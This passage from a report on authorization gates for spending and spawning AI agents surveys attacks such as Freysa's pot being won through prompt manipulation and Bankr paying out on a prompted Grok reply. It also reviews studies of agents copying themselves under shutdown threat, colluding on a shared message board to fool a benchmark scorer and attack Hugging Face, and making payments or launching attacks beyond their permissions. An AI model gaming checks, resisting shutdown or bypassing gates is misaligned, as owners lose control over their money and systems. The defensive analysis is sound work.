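Zhu and Wang's system is probably the closest to the bookshop example. It can replace one agent with two or more children and divide the agent's remaining budget among them. It gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases, but scripts made all the requests, and the budgets counted actions and units of text instead of money. Twenty-four of the cases concern changes to an agent's own code or settings, and only two involve children trying to multiply what their parent had. The system also retires the parent when it creates several children, whereas the bookshop's stock agent has to keep working.

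Khan tested whether live models overspent budgets shared with child agents, but no gate decided which children could be created. L3M's agents also create children and lend them model calls, but Eisenach and colleagues rely on proofs for the limits on creation and lending, and write that no experiment adds to those proofs.

Two other systems require human approval. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment protocol in which a child's limits come out of its parent's budget, but a human must sign for every child. *FactGate* (2026) tests budgets across families of agents, also with human approval for each one, and its budgets limit how much data the agents see. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) deals with agents that create others freely. Its agents share a budget for the probability of harm, so it doesn't cover payments.

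The missing experiment wouldn't cost much. A researcher could give a live stock agent a worthless test currency and a list of titles too long for one helper to finish, so that the agent had a reason to ask for more helpers and funds. Half the runs would have no gate, to show how often the agent exceeds its limits without one. In the other half, with the gate in place, the researcher would count helpers and payments from outside records, interrupt the ledger occasionally, and check whether the prices still arrived.

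## How do gates fail under attack?

In most documented attacks, the attacker reached the money or the data because a safeguard was missing, not because the gate misjudged a request it had the means to judge.

### When text counts as permission

In November 2024, a language model called Freysa guarded a pot of cryptocurrency in a public game. Players paid to send it messages, and anyone who persuaded it to release the money could keep the pot. Its instructions forbade this, but the model itself decided whether to call the transfer function. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. After 482 messages from 195 players, one player got the model to misunderstand what its transfer function did, and it paid out the entire pot of $47,316.

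Freysa resisted 481 of the 482 messages, or 99.8%, and still lost all its funds. At the stated rate, the winning message cost about $420. (The Decoder writes that fees reached $4,500, but that was the cap, which would have taken almost 800 messages to reach.) A newer model would probably resist for longer, but a rule with no exceptions doesn't need a model's judgement. The developers could have enforced the rule by leaving out the transfer function, though that would have made the game impossible to win.

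Most owners want some payments to go through, so permission has to come from somewhere the model can't write to. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate like this, called CommitGate. The agent can pass along an approval number, but CommitGate relies on signed evidence from the service that issued the approval.

A system can also block an action and later carry it out because it has misread other text as authorization. Mu Zi, a developer seeking money for a project, calls this "denial-to-execution drift" in Manifund's *Hardening a fail-closed runtime for agentic AI systems*. The misread text may be a note from another agent, a retrieved document, a tool's output or the agent's own attempt to repair a failure. Instructions that a child agent inherits from its parent's memory could have the same effect.

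Suppose the gate refuses a $250 payment at 10 a.m., and the stock agent adds "$250 for database, waiting to go through" to its task list. At noon another program works through the list as if the owner had approved everything on it, so the payment goes out without anyone having lied.

Mu Zi's document is a funding request for $2,000 to $5,000. It lists 15 families of scenarios and describes a prototype that covers five of them, but it doesn't measure how often real agents drift. The proposed repair is still sensible. In an April 2026 update, Mu Zi reduced it to having the system check, just before it acts, whether that exact action is still authorized. A gate that checked its own records would refuse the $250 again at noon.

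### The confused deputy

Sometimes a gate checks the wrong party's permission. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for some output, the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write there, but it didn't check whether the user was.

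Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, with no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file had grown to 14 "and"s and "or"s, and each new exception made some previously secure program insecure.

He preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and permits its use, so a program that names a file also shows that it has permission to use it. The user would have had no capability for the billing file and so couldn't have passed one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access lists (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*).

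An AI agent is easily confused in this way because it holds its owner's permissions while reading text from strangers. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers anyone who addresses it on the social network X. Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, and Grok's account had one. On 4 May 2026, a stranger prompted Grok to post a public reply that Bankr treated as an order from the wallet's owner, and Bankr sent the stranger 3 billion DRB tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000.

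Bankr's developers had foreseen this and made an earlier version of their agent ignore Grok's replies, but they left out that block when they rewrote the agent. They would have noticed if they had kept one forbidden request from the old version as a test.

The attacker may also have expanded the wallet's permissions without its owner's involvement. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked transfers, whereas CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found such a token already in the wallet. Receiving a token from a stranger should never expand a wallet's permissions.

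Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money came back. According to a group of token holders, the attacker offered to return it only after they had obtained his personal details, so safeguards had little to do with the recovery. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and a switch that lets owners disable payments triggered by replies on X. Owners have to find and use that switch, whereas default deny would keep such payments disabled until an owner enabled them.

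A more general repair is to check the permissions of whoever started the request as well as the agent's own:

permitted actions = permissions(agent) ∩ permissions(requester)

If a customer emails the bookshop and asks the stock agent for $20, the gate refuses the request because customers can't order payments. This works when a request arrives with a verified sender, but less well once the model has read the email, because the gate can't distinguish requests that come from the owner's instructions from those that come from the customer's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It therefore puts the limits outside the model. The simplest such limit for the bookshop is to let the agent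 that reads customers' emails draft payments but not make them.

### Routes that avoid the gate

A gate can't check requests that bypass it. AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether on 18 March 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200 and describes an alleged intruder who got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent instructions. The money came from a "simulation wallet" that the agent used for model portfolios, though it evidently held real money.

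AIXBT's maintainer said that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", but The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggests that the attacker may have manipulated the agent through social media posts, and adds that nobody had published a detailed technical explanation. If the maintainer is right, a model better at resisting manipulation by strangers would have helped little, because the orders came through the operator's own controls.

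The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, which addressed one route of attack. A payment limit enforced by the wallet itself would have covered every route, including any the team didn't know about.

A stolen key is worse than a hijacked dashboard, because whoever has it can pay without using the agent. On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Grok loss, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 users' wallets. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), a security specialist blames misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But one victim saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account, which would fit the theft of private keys. If the attacker stole the keys, stricter rules in Bankr's bot would have made no difference.

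Keys can leak through any service that carries an agent's messages. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances) describes a University of California study of 428 routers, which are services that forward an agent's requests to a model and return the replies. Nine routers inserted malicious code into tool calls, 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet. A gate can check an altered tool call, but it can't check a payment that someone makes elsewhere with a copied key.

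Leaving a usable key within an agent's reach is risky even without an attacker. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an OpenAI research model paid test fees from a wallet it had no permission to use.

The fix is to keep keys out of the agent's memory, files and messages, and to give them only to the component that acts on the gate's approvals, as He and Yu do in KedgeFlow. Sharma and Shah discuss building the gate into the operating system, which closes more of the routes around it but makes the system's most privileged code larger and harder to check. An easier start for a bookshop owner is to list every password and key that can move her money, replace any that an agent has ever seen, and confirm that her payment service refuses requests from anywhere but the gate.

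### Approvals that outlive their reasons

An approval can pass through the right gate and still be out of date. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it. In one of these five, a user approved an action in OpenClaw, the policy became stricter while the action waited in a queue, and OpenClaw carried it out anyway.

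*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running between tasks, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them while an agent is running or make them expire.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes. Five models worked through 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner of the approval or of a related record altered it. The table shows how often each model finished the task without valid authority when no gate rechecked that authority. Each cell covers 36 runs, except those for Claude Fable 5, whose provider declined some requests.

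| Model | No signal of the change | A notice of the change | A tool for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The first column makes the models look a little worse than it should, because in 22 of the 36 runs they couldn't have discovered the change. The last column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol used the checking tool after the change in 34 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Strong models mostly respect a withdrawal when told about it, but an owner can't count on them to check for one.

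The gate therefore has to recheck at the moment of the action and check the evidence as a set. Suppose the owner approves a $20 payment on the terms of a seller's seventh quote. The seller sends an eighth quote, which she also approves, but she then withdraws that second approval. A gate might separately check whether a live approval exists (the first one does) and whether the request matches the current quote (it does). Both checks pass, although she has no live approval for the eighth quote. CommitGate avoids this by requiring every piece of evidence to belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked proof that separate checks can fail in this way even when every record is accurate.

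If one company keeps the approvals and another makes the payments, no single step can both check an approval and make the payment. CommitGate then uses a single-use reservation that expires after *τ* seconds. If both companies' clocks are accurate to within *ε* seconds, nobody can use the reservation more than *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after its issue. With a ten-second expiry and clocks accurate to half a second, a payment could still go out up to 11 seconds after the owner withdrew her approval.

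In the coding tests, three of the models prepared software for release after the owner had secretly withdrawn permission to publish it. They published it in all 12 runs without a permission check and in none with one. In 11 of the runs with the check, they continued after the refusal by using a test site, which they had separate permission to use and which their instructions suggested.

Rechecking doesn't help if the approver saw something different from what the gate received. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in an attack that involved no AI agent. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, a malicious change to an interface made the theft look like a legitimate transaction. At least two of the 17 agent advisories concern a smaller version of this fault, in which the screen left out part of a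 command. Exact binding has to include the display, so the gate should use the same standard-form request it will later enforce to generate the text the owner reads, and that text should show every field.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

A gate can allow a theft even when its decision on each action is correct. In one attack on Claude Code, a malicious instruction in a code file led the agent to read a file of secret keys and then send them out with a common network command. The developers required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but they had exempted this one by mistake. Reading the file was ordinary work for a coding agent, and so was running the command when it didn't send secrets.

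*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses this case and ten other real attacks. All 11 involved information flowing where it shouldn't, but only three involved requests that escaped a check. The sample probably exaggerates the difference, because many of its attacks are data thefts.

Sharma and Shah conclude that checking single actions is "necessary but not sufficient". They list settings that an agent gradually weakens, data that leaks in small pieces, and permissions that grow over several steps. Split payments are a simple example. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* that the same pattern can arise without an attacker.

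If an owner can define the harmful combination of actions exactly, a deterministic gate can block it by keeping a record of past actions. The running total for payments is one example. For data, the gate can apply a narrower version of Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. Once the stock agent has read the names of past buyers, it can't send anything to the price database. With several such rules, the agent might be unable to send anything to anyone after a day's work. Giving the price lookups to a child agent that has never read the names avoids this, as long as the two agents can't share files freely.

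Because nobody can define every harmful sequence in advance, Sharma and Shah expect gates to judge whole histories of behaviour. They warn that this may depend on probabilistic classifiers, which estimate how suspicious a history looks. That would bring back some of Freysa's weakness, since an attacker can keep trying until the estimate is wrong. The damage is smaller if the classifier can only refuse or pause actions, because the fixed rules still apply when it misses an attack and a false alarm just delays the owner.

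Sharma and Shah also suggest putting agents into states such as "restricted" or "quarantined" after simple signals like repeated denials. Both the owner and an attacker can predict how this will behave. If three denials quarantine the stock agent, anyone who can provoke three denials can stop the bookshop from ordering books.

### Breaking the gate on purpose

An attacker who can overload or crash a fail-closed gate can stop every agent that depends on it, whereas a fail-open gate would let those agents continue. The attacker may only want to cause the stoppage, as a competitor or an extortionist might, or may be waiting for the operator to lose patience and turn the gate off.

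No public report appears to describe such an attack on a gate for AI agents, but each part of it is familiar. Kyverno's instructions for an outage involve temporarily removing the gate. After the breach of 14 wallets, Bankr stopped swaps, transfers and new tokens across its platform, which was prudent but also shows how far the effects of one attack can spread. Santos-Grueiro excludes the problem from CommitGate's guarantees, which cover preventing unauthorized actions but not ensuring that authorized ones happen.

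The pressure to turn off the gate during an outage comes partly from assuming that bad requests are as rare as usual. Suppose that after a day's outage each refusal of a good request costs the bookshop $10. If one request in a hundred is bad, as usual, turning off the gate is cheaper as long as a wrong permit costs less than $990. But if somebody caused the outage in order to send bad requests, half of them might be bad, and the threshold drops to $10. The owner often won't know whether the outage was an attack.

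Several defences make the gate harder to stop.

| What the attacker does | Defence | What the defence costs |
|---|---|---|
| Floods the gate with requests | Limit each agent's requests, do the cheapest checks first, and reserve capacity for the owner | A busy but honest agent has to wait |
| Sends a request that crashes the gate | Set that request aside and don't pass it to the next copy | A false denial if the crash had another cause |
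| Ties up the shared budget with purchases that never finish | Limit how much money each agent can have reserved at once | Fewer large purchases at the same time |
| Provokes denials so that an agent goes into quarantine | Quarantine the source of the requests before the agent, and let the owner release either | A compromised agent may keep running for longer |
| Attacks the ledger or another service the gate needs | Keep a capped reserve for essential payments and a separate route for stopping agents | More records to compare afterwards |

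Running three copies of the gate helps against a broken machine, but a request that crashes one copy will probably crash the other two.

The operator also needs an alternative to turning off the gate during a long outage. The owner can write a smaller rule set in advance that permits only a few low-cost actions and relies only on records she keeps locally. She can also wire the off switch to disconnect the payment and spawning tools along with the gate. Her agents could then resume reading the stock list and drafting orders, while an attacker who had waited for her to turn off the gate would have no payment tool to use.

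## How do gates fail under pressure from the agents and their operators?

Gates also come under pressure when nobody is attacking them. Suppose the bookshop's price-finder has 400 titles to look up by 6 p.m., and the gate has just refused to let it start a helper. The price-finder can send the same request again, change the request, or find another route, such as getting an agent that is already running to take half the titles. Owners usually want this persistence, because an agent that gave up at the first broken web page would be useless. But the model may treat a refusal from the gate as the same kind of obstacle as a broken web page, and try to get around it.

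The pressure is greater if the agent has to pay to keep itself running, as an Automaton does. An agent that stops running can't finish its task, so it has a reason to stay funded even if it doesn't fear death.

Gates face less pressure when they explain each refusal, because an agent that gets the same error whether the ledger is broken or the helper is forbidden has good reason to keep trying. But an explanation also shows the agent which part of its request to change.

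### Rewards for the wrong action

Praise for past results can be enough to change what an agent does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested 11 models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a record of its earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Another model judged whether the response was safe.

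In the customer-service cases, the share of GPT-5.2's responses that were unsafe rose from 0% without such a record to 100% with one. One shortcut agents picked up was offering unauthorized refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without the record. An added instruction meant to counter the effect cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service.

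These percentages are rough because there were only 40 cases, but they still show why a refund limit belongs in the refund tool, where it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned from its successes.

### Copying under pressure

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents copy themselves when their work gives them a reason to but no explicit instruction. They ran 21 model configurations as services on a Kubernetes cluster, with ten trials each in two settings. In the load-balancing setting, the agent had to bring response times back down and could do so by starting more copies of itself. In the termination setting, an automatic process kept removing copies, and the agent had to keep its service available. The agents could command the cluster directly, with no gate in between.

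Since copying was a legitimate solution, the more useful measure is how often an agent made more copies than the task needed.

| Model | Too many copies, load balancing | Too many copies, termination threat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 trials | 9 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
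| **All 21 configurations** | **71 of 210** | **67 of 210** |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that survival pressure can bring out aggressive copying, and the increase in Claude Sonnet 4's excess copies is striking. But the total across all models hardly changed, because other models made fewer. Besides adding the threat, the second setting has a harder task and tells the agent that keeping the service available is its "primary mission", so an agent that copies itself is partly following its instructions.

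A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the threat. Four models repeated the load-balancing task with an instruction not to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. They then did it again with the same instruction and a warning that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. The table shows in how many of ten trials each agent copied itself.

| Model | No restriction | Cluster resources forbidden | Forbidden, with shutdown threat |
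|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The threat added one case of copying in 40 trials, which could easily be chance. It is clearer that the written restriction was unreliable, since agents still copied themselves in 21 of 40 trials under it. (Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying, but in their table only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.) The restriction deliberately conflicted with the task, so an agent had to break the restriction or fail the task. Owners often create such conflicts by accident. A gate would settle them the same way every time, though this experiment didn't include one.

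*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reprints the termination figures for the same 21 configurations, so it isn't an independent replication. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) supports the general idea with a different threat. Its agent would lose its job if the company it worked for made repeated losses, and most of the models tested turned to risky behaviour to avoid this. That is only indirect evidence about copying. The models in Zhang and colleagues' tests are also old by now, and newer ones could be better or worse.

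### Impossible tasks and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

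Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but a shared software store did not isolate its users, and about 1,200 agents used it as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

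Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't rely on this method and spent days trying to defeat the check, which OpenAI had not implemented. This suggests that a persistent agent may treat an expected refusal as the next problem to solve.

Self-preservation doesn't explain the incident well, because some agents ran experiments to get information for the others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances.

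OpenAI had started all the agents itself, so a limit on spawning would have made no difference. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to agents that were already running. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. An agent that can assign work to existing agents has little need to create new ones, so an owner who allows her stock agent one helper should also restrict which other agents it can contact.

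*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR didn't investigate how effective the safeguards were, so its report can't be used to determine whether a gate would have stopped the attack. The closest case to an agent funding other agents is still the OpenAI research model that paid fees from a wallet it had no permission to use.

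One simple precaution is to let an agent report that a task can't be done, and to count an accurate report as a success. The price-finder could then return 250 prices at 6 p.m. with an explanation. This removes one reason to bypass the gate, but an agent could also avoid work by falsely reporting that a task can't be done, so the owner would have to check some of the reports.

### How often do agents go out of scope?

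In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published test results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters for dangerous hacking requests) switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

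OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on the test as much as on the model, and an owner can't use either 29.2% or 34 in 54,218 to predict the rate in her shop.

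Neither figure measures spawning or funding, but one of the flagged cases comes close. Astra enabled every available action for an automation, turned off approval for each action and scheduled the automation to run. This left a process with wide permissions and no human check, much like a child agent with an excessive grant. The missing safeguard was a set of approval settings that the agent couldn't change.

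Some unsanctioned actions have reached real systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during another evaluation by the institute. The institute knew of no real-world harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, it explained that the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given.

### A model of unauthorized growth

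Persistence multiplies a gate's errors. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose each agent makes *k* forbidden spawn requests in its lifetime and the gate wrongly permits each one with probability *e*. Then

average number of unauthorized children per agent = *ke*

If *ke* is greater than 1, the family tends to grow. If it is less than 1, the family dies out. Take *k* = 200:

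- **With *e* = 1%,** each agent has two unauthorized children on average, and the tenth generation averages 2¹⁰ = 1,024 agents. About one family in five still dies out by chance.
- **With *e* = 0.1%,** each agent has 0.2 on average. All later generations together come to 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …, or a quarter of an agent.

The threshold is an error rate of *e* = 1/*k*, here 0.5%. Three hundred clean test results would put the upper bound on a gate's error rate at about 1%, so they would not show whether the gate is above or below the threshold. The tester would need about 600 clean results.

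The owner can also reduce *k*. If the gate stops accepting spawn requests from an agent after five refusals, an agent facing the 1% error rate averages about 0.05 unauthorized children instead of two. The limit should apply to the whole tree of agents. Otherwise, each permitted helper would get five more attempts. Refusals caused by a fault in the gate shouldn't count towards the limit, because an outage would then suspend every honest agent that retried.

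#### One hole instead of random errors

In the model, every request has an independent chance of getting through. This assumption roughly fits a gate that uses a language model as a judge, because the judge's answer can vary. If the judge permits a forbidden request 1% of the time, an agent that asks 200 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same request, so repetition alone gains nothing. But its errors are concentrated. Suppose a forbidden request can take 1,000 forms, with different tools, fields or currencies, and the gate wrongly permits exactly one of them. Its error rate over all the forms is 0.1%, the same as in the safe case above. An agent that tries 200 different forms has a 20% chance of finding the hole, and can then use it for every request it has left. On average this gives

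(1 + 2 + … + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 20.1 unauthorized children,

about a hundred times the 0.2 that the independent model predicts. If the agent tells its children about the hole, each of them can use it for all 200 of its own requests.

Similarly, in the Hugging Face attack, one agent found a weakness, another reproduced it and posted the method on the board, and hundreds of others switched to using it. An owner can't foresee this kind of spread from a test that reports only an average error rate.

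Deterministic gates have the compensating advantage that one repair closes the hole for every agent at once. A separate limit on live agents also caps the growth in their number, as long as the hole isn't in the code that counts them.

### Does selection favour agents that find weak gates?

Agents might get better at finding holes in a gate even if none of them is trying to. Suppose 99 agents average 0.8 children each, while one agent that has found a hole averages 1.6 and passes the method on to them. The seventh generation would include about 21 descendants of the 99 and about 27 descendants of the agent that found the hole.

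Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, offers a general theory of this kind of process. It concerns lineages that pursue goals, control a budget, decide how many copies to run, and gain or lose computing capacity according to their performance. The first of its seven laws describes how the average return *f̄* changes over time:

d*f̄*/d*t* = Var(*f*) + *E*

Var(*f*) is the spread in returns between types of agent, and *E* is the effect that changes in the population have on those returns. If *E* never cancels more than a fraction *γ* < 1 of the spread, the average return can't fall. Any type that always does worse than some alternative disappears.

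This theorem is about whatever raises returns. It applies to finding weak gates only if doing so raises a lineage's return and children inherit the ability. Both conditions depend on the particular system, so Vallier's mathematics doesn't establish them. Vallier also reports that a proof-checking program has fully verified only the second and third laws. The proofs of the others, including this one, assume some standard mathematical results.

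According to the theory, engineering agents to have good preferences fails under competition because less constrained rivals take over. Whether they do depends on how someone allocates the computing capacity. If the bookshop owner gives more budget to whichever agent finishes the most tasks, an agent may gain by evading the rules. It loses if she responds to evasion by taking away its budget and its descendants' budgets. But she can punish only the evasions she detects, so this policy also favours those that leave no trace. She therefore needs records that her agents can't edit.

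#### Evidence from small replicators

Experiments confirm that selection can act on self-copying models, at least very small ones. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a population of 100 tiny models that each write a program for training their offspring. Every model had the same computing budget, and models that copied themselves with less compute or more accurately left more descendants. In 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%.

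In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents only by how fast they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its offspring replicated very fast, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. This bears on gates because the selection rule failed even though no model was trying to exploit it.

Hintze also points out that a model that copies its weights exactly doesn't evolve, because its copies don't vary. This may be less reassuring for agents, because children with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, notes and settings. A note recording which request got through is enough to pass on knowledge of a weakness in the gate.

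None of these populations faced a gate. The nearest evidence from a system that spends money is the simulated EternalSeedBox fleet, where less cautious servers created more child servers but did not clearly take over the fleet. It is therefore reasonable to worry that selection will favor agents that find weak gates when agents reproduce for many generations with inherited notes and their own income. This matters much less for a price-finding agent that can't create other agents and stops at 6 p.m.

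### When operators loosen the gate

People also put pressure on gates. Suppose the owner gets 50 approval requests a day and one in 500 is bad. If she approves them all without reading, she is right 99.8% of the time and makes a mistake about once every ten days. Reading a request carefully takes her a minute, and the request is almost always fine, so skimming feels sensible.

Even experts can't read everything that agents produce. METR's investigation had three people on site for a total of six days, with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". An approval is much shorter than a transcript, but the owner has to review it while also running a shop.

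These studies involved no human approvers, so they don't show how often tired approvers make mistakes. The owner can measure her own error rate by occasionally planting a forbidden request in the queue, with the gate set to block it even if she approves it. She would need many such tests, because even if she caught all of the first ten, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Leaving routine cases to fixed rules would probably help more, because she would have fewer requests to review.

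#### Rules that only get wider

People complain when a gate wrongly refuses a request but usually not when it wrongly allows one, so an owner who changes her rules only in response to complaints will tend to loosen them.

False denials tempt operators to make large changes. In the tests on airline bookings, the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. An annoyed operator might have switched off all five gates, including the cancellation gate, which was right in all 161 of its refusals. The better response is the smallest change that fixes the complaint. Singh and Srinivasa, for example, changed a rule to accept a second way of writing a line break, then confirmed that both attacks still failed. Similarly, if the fee for the price database rises from $25 to $27, the owner can raise the limit to $27 for that seller until the end of the month. When the exception expires, she has to reconsider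 it even if nobody has complained.

She might instead remove the limit and add a reminder to the agent's instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested reminders on agents that searched for code online and found malicious projects. A reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe reduced Gemini 3 Pro's use of the malicious code from 95% of cases to 3%, but Kimi K2's only from 88% to 87%. An owner who relied on a reminder could lose nearly all of its benefit by switching models.

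Some operators never install a gate. Zhang and colleagues write that people who run agents on their own clusters typically give them direct permissions, without the access controls that large companies use. They mention one user whose misconfigured agent added copies indefinitely, but give no figures for how common such setups are.

#### A gate that is off for an hour

Turning off a gate during an outage is especially risky when agents keep retrying refused requests. If the price-finder repeats its refused request every ten minutes, it will hit any hour-long gap, even if it doesn't know the gate is off. In the model above, *e* becomes 1 during the gap, so every forbidden request succeeds.

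Turning the gate back on doesn't remove the agents that started while it was off. Some may have grants that look valid, and some may have money. Before the owner lets work resume, she has to compare the running agents with the approvals on record and stop every agent that has no approval.

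## Who may change the rules, and who can stop agents already running?

Whoever can edit a gate's rules can get anything through it. If the bookshop owner allows $25 per helper but the stock agent can edit the file that stores this limit, the agent can raise the limit to $2,500 and then request more than $25 in the usual way. The gate will correctly check the request against the new limit and permit it.

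Adding another rule, such as "only the settings agent may edit limits", leaves open who can edit that rule. The chain of rules has to end with somebody or something that no agent can alter or impersonate, such as one person, a group of separate bodies, or a program that nobody can change.

| | Who can amend the rules? | How quickly can they correct a mistake? | How could someone capture control? |
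|---|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | The owner | Within minutes, though an agent may act on the old rule until it checks again | Steal her password or mislead her |
| **Separate bodies, as in AgentCity** | Agents vote on tasks and budgets, and a human panel controls the rest | After a vote or a panel decision, though software can freeze suspicious work first | Bribe the panel or register many voting agents |
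| **A frozen smart contract** | Nobody | Never, so the owner has to start again with a new contract | Steal the agent's key or control the information the contract relies on |

### One owner

A single owner can change a rule as soon as she notices a mistake, but an agent may already have read the old version. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiations, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agreement would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given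 the company time to cancel.

This arrangement is vulnerable because one password controls everything. A thief who has it can raise every limit in a minute. The owner can also loosen the rules herself when she is tired of approving requests.

She can reduce both risks by making it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one. A lower limit could take effect immediately, while a higher one could wait until the next morning unless a second person confirms it. A thief could still stop the shop's orders by cutting its limits, but would have to wait to steal more than the existing limits allow. The owner should also give someone else the power to stop her agents, in case she is on a plane when something goes wrong. That person doesn't need the power to raise limits.

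### AgentCity's separate bodies

When agents belong to many companies, each company may be unwilling to let another write all the rules. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose dividing the work of government. Agents vote on how to carry out projects, ordinary software executes the decisions, and humans judge violations. The rules are smart contracts on a public blockchain, where anyone can read them.

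These contracts have three levels. Agents write the lowest level, which sets the budget, deadline and quality standard for each task. The middle level consists of procedural contracts, which define how agents vote and how humans settle disputes. The top level sets the economy's purpose and its hard limits. Agents can't change the upper two levels, so they can't rewrite the standards by which others judge them.

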